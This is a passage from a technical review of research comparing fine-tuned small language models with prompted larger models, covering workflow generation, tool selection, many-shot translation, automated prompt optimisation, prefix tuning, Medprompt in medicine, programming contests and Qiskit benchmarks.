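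Christou and Tsoumakas point out that part of the drop may come from prompting a model in a different format from the one it trained on. They also didn't test models trained without examples and then prompted with them, so two examples in the prompt might have helped those models too. A team that trains a very small model with examples in its inputs has to keep supplying them for as long as it uses the model.

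The two failed runs show how fragile fine-tuned small models can be. One 3B model scored zero because it began its answers with reasoning instead of a label. Another scored 0.28 because it used relation names from the wrong dataset. In both cases, the versions trained and prompted with two examples worked normally.

### Writing workflows in a fixed notation

*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that requires output longer than a label. The task comes from ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes. A user describes a process in plain English, such as reassigning an employee's open incidents when the employee becomes inactive. The model has to write the process as a workflow in JSON, a structured text format, with the right steps in the right order and the right database tables and values in each step.

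The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-Nemo-12B on 1,512 real workflows from inside the company and 766 simpler ones that they wrote themselves. Their system first writes an outline and then fills in the details of each step, so the workflows gave about 9,300 training examples. Every model in the comparison received suggestions from a search of the customer's own steps and tables, because each customer's installation differs.

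The comparison models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, the reasoning model o3-mini and an instruct version of the same Mistral model without the company's training. Their prompts included guidelines, constraints and examples of how the constraints apply, and averaged about 6,000 tokens for an outline. But these models all shared the same two prompt templates, so none had a prompt written specifically for it.

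The team treated each workflow as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn the model's version into the reference version. On 30 workflows, these scores agreed fairly well with experts' ratings (a correlation of 0.78). The fine-tuned model beat the best prompted models by 7.2 points on 108 requests from expert users, and by 12.4 points on about 1,000 workflows from ten customers whose data was not used in training. The paper's summary gives the average of these two gains, about 10%. The Mistral model without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini all did poorly.

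The error analysis shows that the fine-tuned model wasn't better at everything. The team looked at how the three best models did on different kinds of requests from the expert users:

| Requests involving | Fine-tuned 12B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, parallel branches and error handling | 63.8 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| Detailed inputs, such as trigger conditions | 67.3 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
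| Features specific to ServiceNow | 66.8 | 61.6 | 54.6 |
| Steps that the user implied but did not state | 65.1 | 57.6 | 58.5 |

The small model did best where the answer depended on the company's own conventions. For example, when a user writes "lookup incident tasks and close them", the workflow needs a loop that the user didn't mention, and the people who labelled the training data had instructions for such cases. The model did worse on requests with complicated logic, where it often left out a step that another step depended on. Some of these groups contain only a handful of requests, so the individual scores are rough. GPT-4o broke the basic rules of workflow structure in 17.3% of its answers to the expert users, while Gemini broke them less often than the fine-tuned model did.

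The study compared the fine-tuned model only with models from 2024 or early 2025. Newer reasoning models should handle complicated logic better, and Gemini 2.0 Flash already handled it better than the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's advantage on company conventions might last longer, but a longer prompt could state many of those conventions. The study is good evidence for training a small model in 2025, but weaker evidence for doing so now.

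### Choosing and calling tools

Many AI systems use tools, which are outside programs or web services that a model can call to do things such as book a flight. When thousands are available, their descriptions don't fit in the prompt, so the system must pick out the few that a request needs. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to select tools, using ToolBench, a collection of web services. They had 21,361 training requests, covering 1,419 tools, and 2,124 test requests.

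Their system works in three stages. The model splits the request into steps, a search program finds up to fifteen candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one candidate per step. Supervised training came first, on examples written by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model of about 400 billion parameters. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a separate reward for each of the model's two jobs. For picking, the reward was 1 for the right tool and 0 for anything else. For splitting, it combined two quantities:

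precision = (steps that lead to a needed tool) / (all steps)

recall = (1/N) · Σ 1/ρ

N is the number of tools the request needs, and ρ is the position at which the search lists each one it finds. Suppose a user wants a flight and a hotel, and the model writes a step for each plus an unnecessary one about the weather. If the search for the flight step lists the flight tool first and the search for the hotel step lists the hotel tool second, precision is 2/3 and recall is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. The reward is their harmonic mean, about 0.71. It would rise if the model dropped the weather step or worded the hotel step so that the search listed the hotel tool first.

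A request counted as a success only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. The 8B model succeeded on 20.5% of requests before training, 36.2% after supervised training and 41.5% after reinforcement learning. Even the 1.7B model finished at 37.6%. Llama 4 Maverick, working from prompts with solved examples, reached 30.6% at best over four different set-ups. The researchers then ran the trained models on other tool collections without further training:

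| Tool collection | Llama 4 Maverick, best prompted result | Qwen3 8B, trained on ToolBench G3 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (same tools as in training) | 30.6% | 41.5% |
| ToolBench G2 (mostly new tools) | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| Gorilla (one tool per request) | 16.0% | 29.9% |
| CRAFT (one tool per request) | 47.9% | 69.0% |
| TaskBench (several tools, new domains) | 80.6% | 72.8% |

The skill of picking a tool from a list transferred well, but splitting a request into steps transferred less well. On TaskBench, the large model won by about 8 points with a method that didn't split requests beforehand. Zhou and colleagues concluded that planning needs some knowledge of the domain.

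Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, is not a strong baseline by late 2026, and the study includes no newer large model. Maverick also generated the training examples, so the result shows that a student model can outperform its teacher when reinforcement learning has correct answers to check against. In the three-stage system, Maverick succeeded on only 10.1% of requests, about half the rate of the 8B model before fine-tuning.

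In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a fine-tuned small model looked less appealing when compared with stronger prompted models. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) The paper used LoRA to train a 4B model to select tools. On 79 tasks with 42 tools available, training raised the share of tasks for which the model selected every needed tool from 89.9% to 100%, and on reworded versions of the tasks from 87.3% to 96.4%. An agent using the fine-tuned model to select tools completed 93.2% of 118 whole tasks, compared with 96.6% when a prompted Qwen model selected them. The paper treats this difference of about four tasks as noise, especially as the fine-tuned model was slightly better at finding the right tools. The fine-tuned model was also slower, taking 1.6 seconds with 30 candidate tools, while prompted models of 26 to 27 billion parameters took 0.75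 to 0.9 seconds. Smaller models aren't always faster, because speed also depends on the software and on how the model produces its output.

*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues, 2025) makes the most dramatic but least convincing claim about small models and tools. At Amazon Web Services, the team trained OPT-350M, which Meta released in 2022, on 187,542 ToolBench examples to write out the whole sequence of thoughts and tool calls needed to fulfil a request. It passed 77.55% of 1,100 test requests, compared with 30.18% for the better version of ToolLLaMA, a 7B model already trained for tools, 26.00% for ChatGPT and 2.73% for Claude.

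Jhandi and colleagues list ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters and Claude at 52 billion, which suggests versions from around 2023. ChatGPT also judged whether each solution dealt with the request, and the test did not require the tool calls to run. A model trained on a very large number of successful transcripts could learn to write something that looks like success. The researchers acknowledge that they optimised the model for ToolBench's evaluation criteria and that it may not work with other tools. The score of 77.55% is therefore weak evidence that the tools would have returned what the user wanted.

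### When there are too few examples

Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, had 148 examples, compared with hundreds of thousands at Airbnb and up to 200,000 for the relation models. The task was to mark adult learners' short answers by deciding whether the learner had shown an understanding of each idea the answer should contain. The researchers trained the models on answers from 42 lessons and tested them on three unseen lessons, about diodes, military leadership and suicide prevention. Prompts could contain solved examples from the lesson being marked.

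| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 58.7% | 0.165 |
| Same, 3 passes over the data | 58.6% | 0.078 |
| Same, 6 passes | 57.1% | 0.408 |
| Same, 9 passes | 55.4% | 0.376 |
| Same, 6 passes, with about 1,000 synthetic examples added | 72.1% | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no training | 81.2% | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 78.9% | 0.735 |

On the 148 real examples alone, training raised the Llama model's F1 but slightly lowered its accuracy. The untrained model had marked almost everything as wrong. After six passes it marked more answers as right, which raises F1, but it was no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Fine-tuning changed GPT-4o-mini in a similar way. It found 74% of the correct ideas, up from 55%, but only 75% of the credit it gave was correct, down from 94%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a teacher minds missed credit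 or undeserved credit more.

Adding synthetic examples helped much more. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash generated about a thousand of them for 45 cents, and with them the Llama model came close to GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning on F1, though it remained 9 points behind on accuracy. The task is also harder to learn from examples than the others in this section because each new lesson brings new ideas to look for, and training a model to mark biology answers doesn't teach it what a good answer about diodes contains.

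### What the successful cases share

In the studies where training worked well, the training data was plentiful and closely resembled the real task. About 9,300 examples were enough for ServiceNow's workflows, and the ambiguity test described earlier needed only about 3,500. There is probably no fixed minimum, because the number needed depends on how far the model starts from the target and how much the inputs vary. But 148 examples across 42 lessons was too few for an 8B model.

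The right answers also depended on conventions that were unavailable to a general-purpose model. An Airbnb moderator, a GPT-4o annotator and a ServiceNow engineer all make many small decisions about borderline cases, and thousands of labelled examples record those decisions more fully than most prompts do. That is why a prompt that spells out the conventions can close the gap with fine-tuning, as Airbnb's 2,700-word prompt did for the frontier models.

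The margins fit this explanation. The 350M tool-calling model led by more than 50 points over a version of ChatGPT that was probably two years old. The relation models led by about 15 points on the general sets over GPT-5.4, which had no examples and no written reasoning. ServiceNow's lead was about 10 points over models with long prompts, and Airbnb's was close to zero over recent models with a detailed prompt. The tasks and measures differ, so the trend is only suggestive, but the margins seem to depend on the competing model's prompt and age as much as on the strength of fine-tuning.

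The workflow and tool-selection systems also put facts that change in the prompt, as the earlier evidence on training in new facts would suggest. ServiceNow's system searches each customer's steps and tables at the time of the request. The tool-selection models read the tool descriptions in their prompts, so Zhou and colleagues could switch to new tools without retraining. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) describes a small model that writes workflows for another low-code platform. The model was fine-tuned with LoRA because the task has "stable domain boundaries", but the paper describes retrieval as still useful for dynamic information.

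Retrieval helps less when the rules themselves change, because the model has learned the old rules from its training examples. Changing a policy means collecting new labels and training again. Gibson and Elmalaha report the strongest result here for fine-tuning, but they advise that a frontier model with a good prompt is often the better choice for low-volume tasks or tasks whose rules change from week to week.

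## How far can prompting alone take a newer model?

A good prompt can often do for a newer model what fine-tuning does for a smaller one. In 2023, GPT-4 with an elaborate prompt scored higher on medical exams than models tuned for medicine. A year later, a reasoning model scored higher still with a plain question and no examples. Prompting methods range from pasting in a few examples to running an optimiser for thousands of trials. Newer models seem to gain little from examples that show them how to reason, and much more from examples that contain information they lack.

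### From a few examples to a thousand

The simplest method is to write instructions, pick a few solved examples by hand and send them with every request. Fixed examples suit some requests better than others, so retrieval can instead supply the solved examples most similar to each new question. If the context window is long enough, the prompt can include hundreds or thousands of examples, which researchers call many-shot prompting.

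In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) compared these methods for translating English into ten languages that are rare in pre-training data, such as Efik, Ladin and Mauritian Creole. They chose examples from a pool of 1,012 translated sentences, either at random or with BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the average scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's letters and words match a reference translation.

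| Examples in the prompt | Random choice | Most similar (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Fifty similar examples did as well as 250 random ones, and 250 similar ones did almost as well as 1,000. At 1,000, the two selection methods had to give similar results because both prompts contained nearly the whole pool. Giving Gemini 1,000 examples instead of none raised its score by 3.7 to 35.6 points, depending on the language. Lu and colleagues also tried Bible verses as examples in seven of the languages. Adding more verses helped little or made the translations worse, so the examples need to resemble the text being translated.

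Whether a few similar examples are enough depends on the task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested 12 models on two kinds of task. When a model needed only the few most similar examples, the best of the 12 did well with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. When it had to combine information from all the examples, many models got much worse at only 16,000 tokens. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found across 18 datasets that careful selection of examples matters less once the context window is long, and that collecting enough examples to fill the window is the harder problem.

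Lu and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train Gemma 3 27B on all 1,012 sentences to translate English into Efik, then tested it with and without examples in the prompt.

| Gemma 3 27B, English to Efik | No examples | 5 similar | 25 similar | 250 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,012 sentences | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

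Fine-tuning Gemma helped about as much as putting ten similar examples in the prompt, which gave a score of 27.0. Doing both was slightly better than doing either alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.5 with five examples and no fine-tuning, so switching to a stronger model helped more than anything tried on Gemma. The fine-tuning used only a thousand sentences, which is very little for a new language, and it would probably help more with a larger training set.

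*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found the same trade-off with an older model. A version of Llama 2 7B adapted for long prompts kept improving past 2,000 examples, and sometimes beat models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset. But many-shot prompting makes the model process all the examples again for each request, unless the provider can reuse earlier computation. Lu and colleagues' experiments cost more than $30,000 in model provider fees.

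### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

Instructions can also improve through trial and error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated the process that a person goes through when revising a prompt:

1. A program splits the training questions into one set for finding mistakes and another for comparing prompts. It scores a simple starting prompt on the second set.
2. It picks a prompt from those it has so far and runs the model on a few questions from the first set, recording the reasoning, tool calls and answers.
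3. An evaluator scores each answer and, where possible, explains in words what went wrong. For code, the explanation could be a compiler's error message.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the records and the explanations, and writes a revised prompt.
5. If the revised prompt does better on the same few questions, the program keeps it and scores it on the comparison set.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, then returns the prompt with the best average. In step 2, it finds which prompts have the top score on each comparison question and favours those that lead on the most questions. For example, a prompt that leads on six questions would be twice as likely to be picked as one that leads on three. A prompt with a poor average can therefore still be picked if it works on a question where the others fail, which makes the search less likely to get stuck refining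 one idea. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

One of the starting prompts was a single line asking for a second search query, given a question and a summary of the first search's results. The final version was more than a page long. It explained that the first search usually covers only one part of the question and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the query should name the region.

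Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement fine-tuning. They gave GRPO 24,000 trial runs on each task and GEPA about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Qwen3 8B, score out of 100 | Starting prompt | After GRPO training | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
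| Using an outside model without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA did best on tasks where a written strategy could help, such as deciding what to search for next. Training did better on competition mathematics, which probably depends more on skill than on strategy, although that result comes from only the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The comparison may also understate what training can do. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of runs for GRPO, and they did not compare GEPA with supervised fine-tuning.

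The GPT-4.1 Mini result is more relevant to newer models that users can't train. GEPA raised its average from 53.0 to 65.2, a larger gain than Qwen's. MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that selects solved examples as well as instructions, raised it to only 58.7, with prompts up to nine times as long as GEPA's. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, so a tuned prompt can still help after a change of model, whereas a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

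GEPA can also put technical knowledge into a prompt. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new kind of AMD processor and measured how much of the processor's capacity the programs used. With up to ten attempts and the error messages from each, GPT-4o averaged 4.3%. Retrieving passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.3%. With a single prompt written by GEPA, GPT-4o reached 26.9% without retrieving anything as it worked.

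Prompt wording can hurt as much as it helps, even with a reasoning model. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for damaging prompts, it found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt added only trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the normal instructions. The model ended most responses by copying the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of replacing it with a number.

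### Training a prefix instead of writing one

The next method replaces the words of the prompt with numbers. When a model reads a prompt, each attention layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares it with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. A prompt influences the answer only through these keys and values. Prefix tuning adds extra keys and values that don't come from any text, and trains them directly. For token i, the output of the layer becomes

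yᵢ = Σₚ αᵢₚ Pₚ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where P stands for the trained values, v for the values calculated from the actual text, and the weights α add up to 1. Training uses the same next-token loss as fine-tuning, but each gradient step changes only the prefix and leaves the model's weights fixed.

In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach reasoning by training a prefix for Qwen2.5 7B on worked solutions. With the prefix, the model got 41.9% right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. That was about 11% better than full fine-tuning, with answers 34% shorter, though on so few questions the margin of error is about seven points either way. On AIME problems, the prefix did no better than the untrained model, which got about 13% right, and fine-tuning lowered the score to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues suspect this was because they had removed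 training examples longer than 4,096 tokens, and competition mathematics needs long reasoning.

They also proved that a prefix can sometimes do what LoRA can't. Suppose an input's tokens all lie along a single line in the model's internal space, and the layer has to send two kinds of token in two new directions. LoRA's correction multiplies the input, so it can add only one new direction, however high its rank, while two prefix values can point in the two needed directions. In general, LoRA can add no more new directions than its own rank or the rank of the input, whichever is smaller, but a prefix can add as many as it has values. This matters less with long, varied inputs, where an engineer can usually raise LoRA's rank instead.

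In practice, a learned prefix is closer to fine-tuning than to prompting. It needs a training set, gradient steps and access to the model's internals, so a customer who only sends text to a hosted model can't use it. The software that most companies use to run open models doesn't support it well. Gupta and colleagues tested it only on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 7B, so their results don't show how much it would help a newer model.

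### How general models overtook specialised ones in medicine

Early medical language models trained on biomedical text, such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, clearly beat the general models of their time. By 2023 the strongest medical model was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether GPT-4 could beat it through prompting alone, using a method they called Medprompt.

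In the first stage, GPT-4 answers the practice questions that come with each test and writes out its reasoning. The program discards the questions GPT-4 gets wrong, since its reasoning on them is suspect. For each new question, the program adds the five most similar remaining practice questions to the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning and answers. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time because models tend to favour certain positions. The program takes the most common answer.

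The table shows some of the results in per cent. The column for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, comes from the follow-up study a year later.

| Test | GPT-4, five fixed examples | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | o1-preview, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing questions) | 81.4 | 86.5 | 90.2 | 96.0 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.4 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
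| Anatomy | 80.0 | 84.4 | 89.6 | 93.3 |
| College medicine | 76.9 | 83.2 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 86.4 | 88.7 | 95.8 | 93.6 |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on four of these five tests. With Medprompt, it scored higher on all five and matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine tests in the study. On MedQA, written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the choice of examples and repeated answering added 2.2 each. Examples with GPT-4's own reasoning also worked better than examples written by clinicians (86.9% against 83.8%). Nothing in the method is specific to medicine, and it raised scores by about as much in subjects such as law and accounting.

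The Medprompt study compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, which is built on a different underlying model, so its results can't separate the effect of prompting from GPT-4's general strength. Med-PaLM 2 used extensive prompting too, with up to 44 model calls per question. Medprompt also relied on specialised data, but it put the practice questions in the prompt instead of training on them.

In the follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview, with no examples and one call per question, beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on most tests. It had learned in training to do much of what Medprompt did through prompting. The most expensive part of Medprompt, taking a majority vote over several answers, still improved o1-preview on every test. Answering all 1,273 MedQA questions cost about $5 at 88% accuracy with GPT-4o and a few examples, about $50 at 92% with GPT-4o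 and Medprompt, and about $500 at 96% with o1-preview answering each question five times.

MedQA has since become less useful for comparing models. Some of its questions have wrong answers or missing information, and Nori and colleagues thought o1-preview might already have reached the highest score the test allows. These tests are also all multiple choice, which is very different from treating patients.

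### What happened in programming contests

A similar change took place in competitive programming, where one company, OpenAI, built both the specialised system and the general one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students. OpenAI gave the model more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and built a separate system to choose which of its answers to submit.

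For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same output on all of them. The system ranked the groups using a learned score and the test results, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field, whereas submitting 50 programs at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360, so the system often failed to select good programs that o1-ioi had written.

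OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, had no contest-specific system. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem from a single prompt, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. It scored 396 points, enough for a gold medal. In some cases, o3 had written a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one, which did part of the job of the hand-built system. The ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, show how much each step contributed:

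| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with extra coding training | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, with its full selection system | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8% |

Specialising o1 raised its contest rating by more than 500 points, but o3, the next general model, gained about as much again. Prompting alone doesn't explain o3's gain, because OpenAI trained it with much more reinforcement learning than o1. o3 also improved outside contests, scoring about 23 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

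Hand-built selection was still worth using on a weaker general model than o3, which no longer needed it. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025).

### Do solved examples still help reasoning models?

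Nori and colleagues found that adding five examples to the prompt lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA, and that examples made little difference or did harm on the other tests. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Telling the model to take its time made it reason for longer and get more answers right.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports the same problem in five smaller reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Adding solved examples with long written reasoning to the prompt lowered their scores on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, even though the researchers had chosen examples relevant to each question. Two of the models had been trained on reasoning in the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation.

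Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) included newer and larger models in a May 2026 test, *Qiskit QuantumKatas*. They adapted 350 quantum programming exercises from a Microsoft course to Qiskit, a Python library, ran 16 models on them with seven different prompts, and checked each program by simulating a quantum computer. They work at IBM, which also develops models specialised in Qiskit. The table shows four of the prompts.

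| Prompt | Average of 16 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions, no examples | 55.4% | 24.9% | 83.1% |
| Detailed instructions, no examples | 50.8% | 17.7% | 80.3% |
| Short instructions, five solved examples | 57.8% | 32.3% | 82.6% |
| Request for step-by-step working | 56.3% | 31.4% | 79.7% |

Five examples raised the lowest score by more than seven points, while the highest fell by the equivalent of two exercises. The examples all came from the basic exercises, so they could teach Qiskit's conventions but not the harder algorithms. Weaker models often failed by using outdated or misspelled parts of the library, and the examples may have corrected some of these errors. The strongest models mostly wrote code that ran but gave the wrong result, which basic examples can't fix. The detailed instructions probably did worst because they specified imports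 and a version number that conflicted with what models had already learned.

Asking for step-by-step working was the best prompt for three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemma 4 26B, by 2.9 to 4.0 points. For the other thirteen, it did worse than the best alternative, which the paper describes as a loss in performance. This overstates the harm, because it compares one prompt with the best of six others, and the highest of six noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. On average, the step-by-step prompt did slightly better than short instructions alone.

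But some of the losses are too large to be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 66.9% with the step-by-step prompt and 78.0% with its best alternative. Cruz-Benito and Faro think that models lost track between the explanation and the code. With this prompt, the models' code used an undefined name 245 times, compared with 61 times when the prompt had five examples. Two of the three models that gained had special training in reasoning, but GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, lost 3.7 points. Each model ran only once per prompt, so differences of a point or two mean little for any single model.

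Examples may serve two purposes, which would help reconcile these results. Examples that show how to work through a problem add little to a model that already does so, and they can distract it. Examples that contain information the model lacks, such as Efik sentences or a company's own rules, still help. The translation study found gains with up to 1,000 examples, and Airbnb's long prompt with worked cases helped frontier models a little. None of these studies tested this distinction directly by giving one reasoning model both kinds of example on the same task.

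### Could the newer models have seen the answers already?

Most of the tests in this section are public, so a newer model may have seen the questions and answers in pre-training. A high score without fine-tuning would then reflect memory more than ability, which would exaggerate the lead of new general models over older specialised ones. It could also make prompting methods look less useful than they are, since examples can't add much when the model already remembers the answer.

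In the Medprompt study, Nori and colleagues found no signs that GPT-4 had memorised the tests, but they acknowledge that their method can't rule it out. They also kept a fifth of each test aside until the end, and GPT-4 scored 91.3% on that part and 90.6% on the rest. The similar scores show that they had not fitted the prompt to particular questions, but not whether GPT-4 had seen the questions in pre-training.

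Tests written after a model's training data ends are more convincing. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview 275 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the model's training data ended. It got 98.2% right without examples in the prompt, while GPT-4 with Medprompt got 92.7%. OpenAI also used Codeforces contests and IOI problems from after its models' training data ended, and searched the data for copies. That makes it unlikely that o3 had memorised the answers, although OpenAI was checking its own models and outsiders can't repeat the checks.

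The case is weaker for the quantum exercises, because the originals have been public since 2018. Cruz-Benito and Faro argue that models were not simply translating remembered solutions. If they had been, most errors should have come from converting the code to Qiskit, but code that ran but gave wrong results was about twice as common as errors that suggest a bad conversion. The models' solutions also differed considerably. This is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, but a model could still have learned a good deal from seeing the originals.

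Private test data gives the best protection against a model having seen the answers in training. The labels in Airbnb's test had never been public, and frontier models with a detailed prompt still roughly matched Airbnb's fine-tuned model. However, this was only one task, and its rules fit into a prompt.

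## What happened to the models fine-tuned for quantum programming?

In 2024, IBM more than doubled a code model's score on quantum programming tasks by training it further on quantum code, and the trained model beat larger general ones. By March 2026, 12 of 15 general models scored higher with only the task in the prompt, and by October the best of them passed nearly every standard task. Specialised training still helps small models, adding about 10 to 20 points in IBM's own tests, but it no longer produces the best model. The size of the gap is harder to determine because scores depend heavily on how each team ran the benchmark.

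### Qiskit and its benchmark

Ordinary computers store information in bits, which are 0 or 1. Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of the two until a measurement gives one or the other. A quantum program usually describes a circuit, a sequence of operations (called gates) on the qubits, followed by measurements. Qiskit is IBM's open-source Python library for writing circuits and running them on a quantum computer or a simulator. It is hard for language models because there is little Qiskit code to learn from, and the library changes so fast that much of the public code relies on features that newer versions have dropped.

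Models' quantum programming skill is usually tested with *Qiskit HumanEval* (Vishwakarma, Harkins and colleagues, 2024). Qiskit experts wrote its tasks from scratch and reviewed one another's work. Each task gives the model the start of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and hidden tests check the result. In the simplest task, the function has to return a circuit with a given number of qubits. The prompt contains the import line and the function's first line, so the model only has to add one more. The test calls the function with the number three and checks that the circuit has three qubits. Another task asks for a Bell state, in which the measurements of two qubits always agree. Its test checks that the only results are 00 and 11, and that 00 comes up between 40% and 60% of the time.

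The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the tests. The early version had 101 tasks and the public one has 151, of which 78 are basic, 68 intermediate and 5 difficult. With so few tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way on 101 tasks and 8 points on 151.

### 2024: a specialised model beats larger ones

IBM's first specialised model started from Granite-20B, a general code model with 20 billion parameters. Dupuis, Buratti and colleagues (2024), in *Qiskit Code Assistant*, collected openly licensed Qiskit projects from GitHub and removed duplicates, deprecated code and anything last updated before 2023. This left 88 million tokens, 80 million of which were not in the base model's training data. They continued pre-training the model on this code for about three passes, repeating the code from Qiskit's official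 repositories ten or eleven times in each pass because it was the most reliable. They then trained the model to follow instructions, using about 13,000 general examples and 3,700 synthetic ones about Qiskit.

The table compares the result with other open code models. The last column shows the original HumanEval, a set of ordinary Python tasks.

| Model | Qiskit HumanEval (101 tasks) | HumanEval |
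|---|---|---|
| Granite-20B | 20.8% | 38.4% |
| Granite-20B after Qiskit training | 46.5% | 36.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 37.6% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, base | 39.6% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, instruct | 35.6% | 68.9% |
| CodeLlama-34B, Python version | 26.7% | 52.4% |

Training raised the number of Qiskit tasks the 20B Granite model passed from 21 to 47, far more than chance would explain. It passed only seven more tasks than the best rival, a gap that chance could explain. General programming skill did not predict Qiskit skill well. The instruct version of DeepSeek-Coder was the best at ordinary Python but passed fewer Qiskit tasks than its base version. Vishwakarma and colleagues trained an 8B Granite model in much the same way, on about 50 million tokens. It also passed 47 tasks, up from 29, so the 20B model's extra size brought no visible benefit.

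These comparisons left out the strongest general models of the time, such as GPT-4, and gave none of the models any Qiskit documentation or solved examples. When other researchers tested GPT-4o in 2026, it scored 44.4% on the 151-task version with no examples. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the same month IBM's paper appeared, so the specialised model may never have had a clear lead over the best general models of its time. However, the task sets differ, and the researchers may have tested a later update of GPT-4o.

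### March 2026: general models pull ahead

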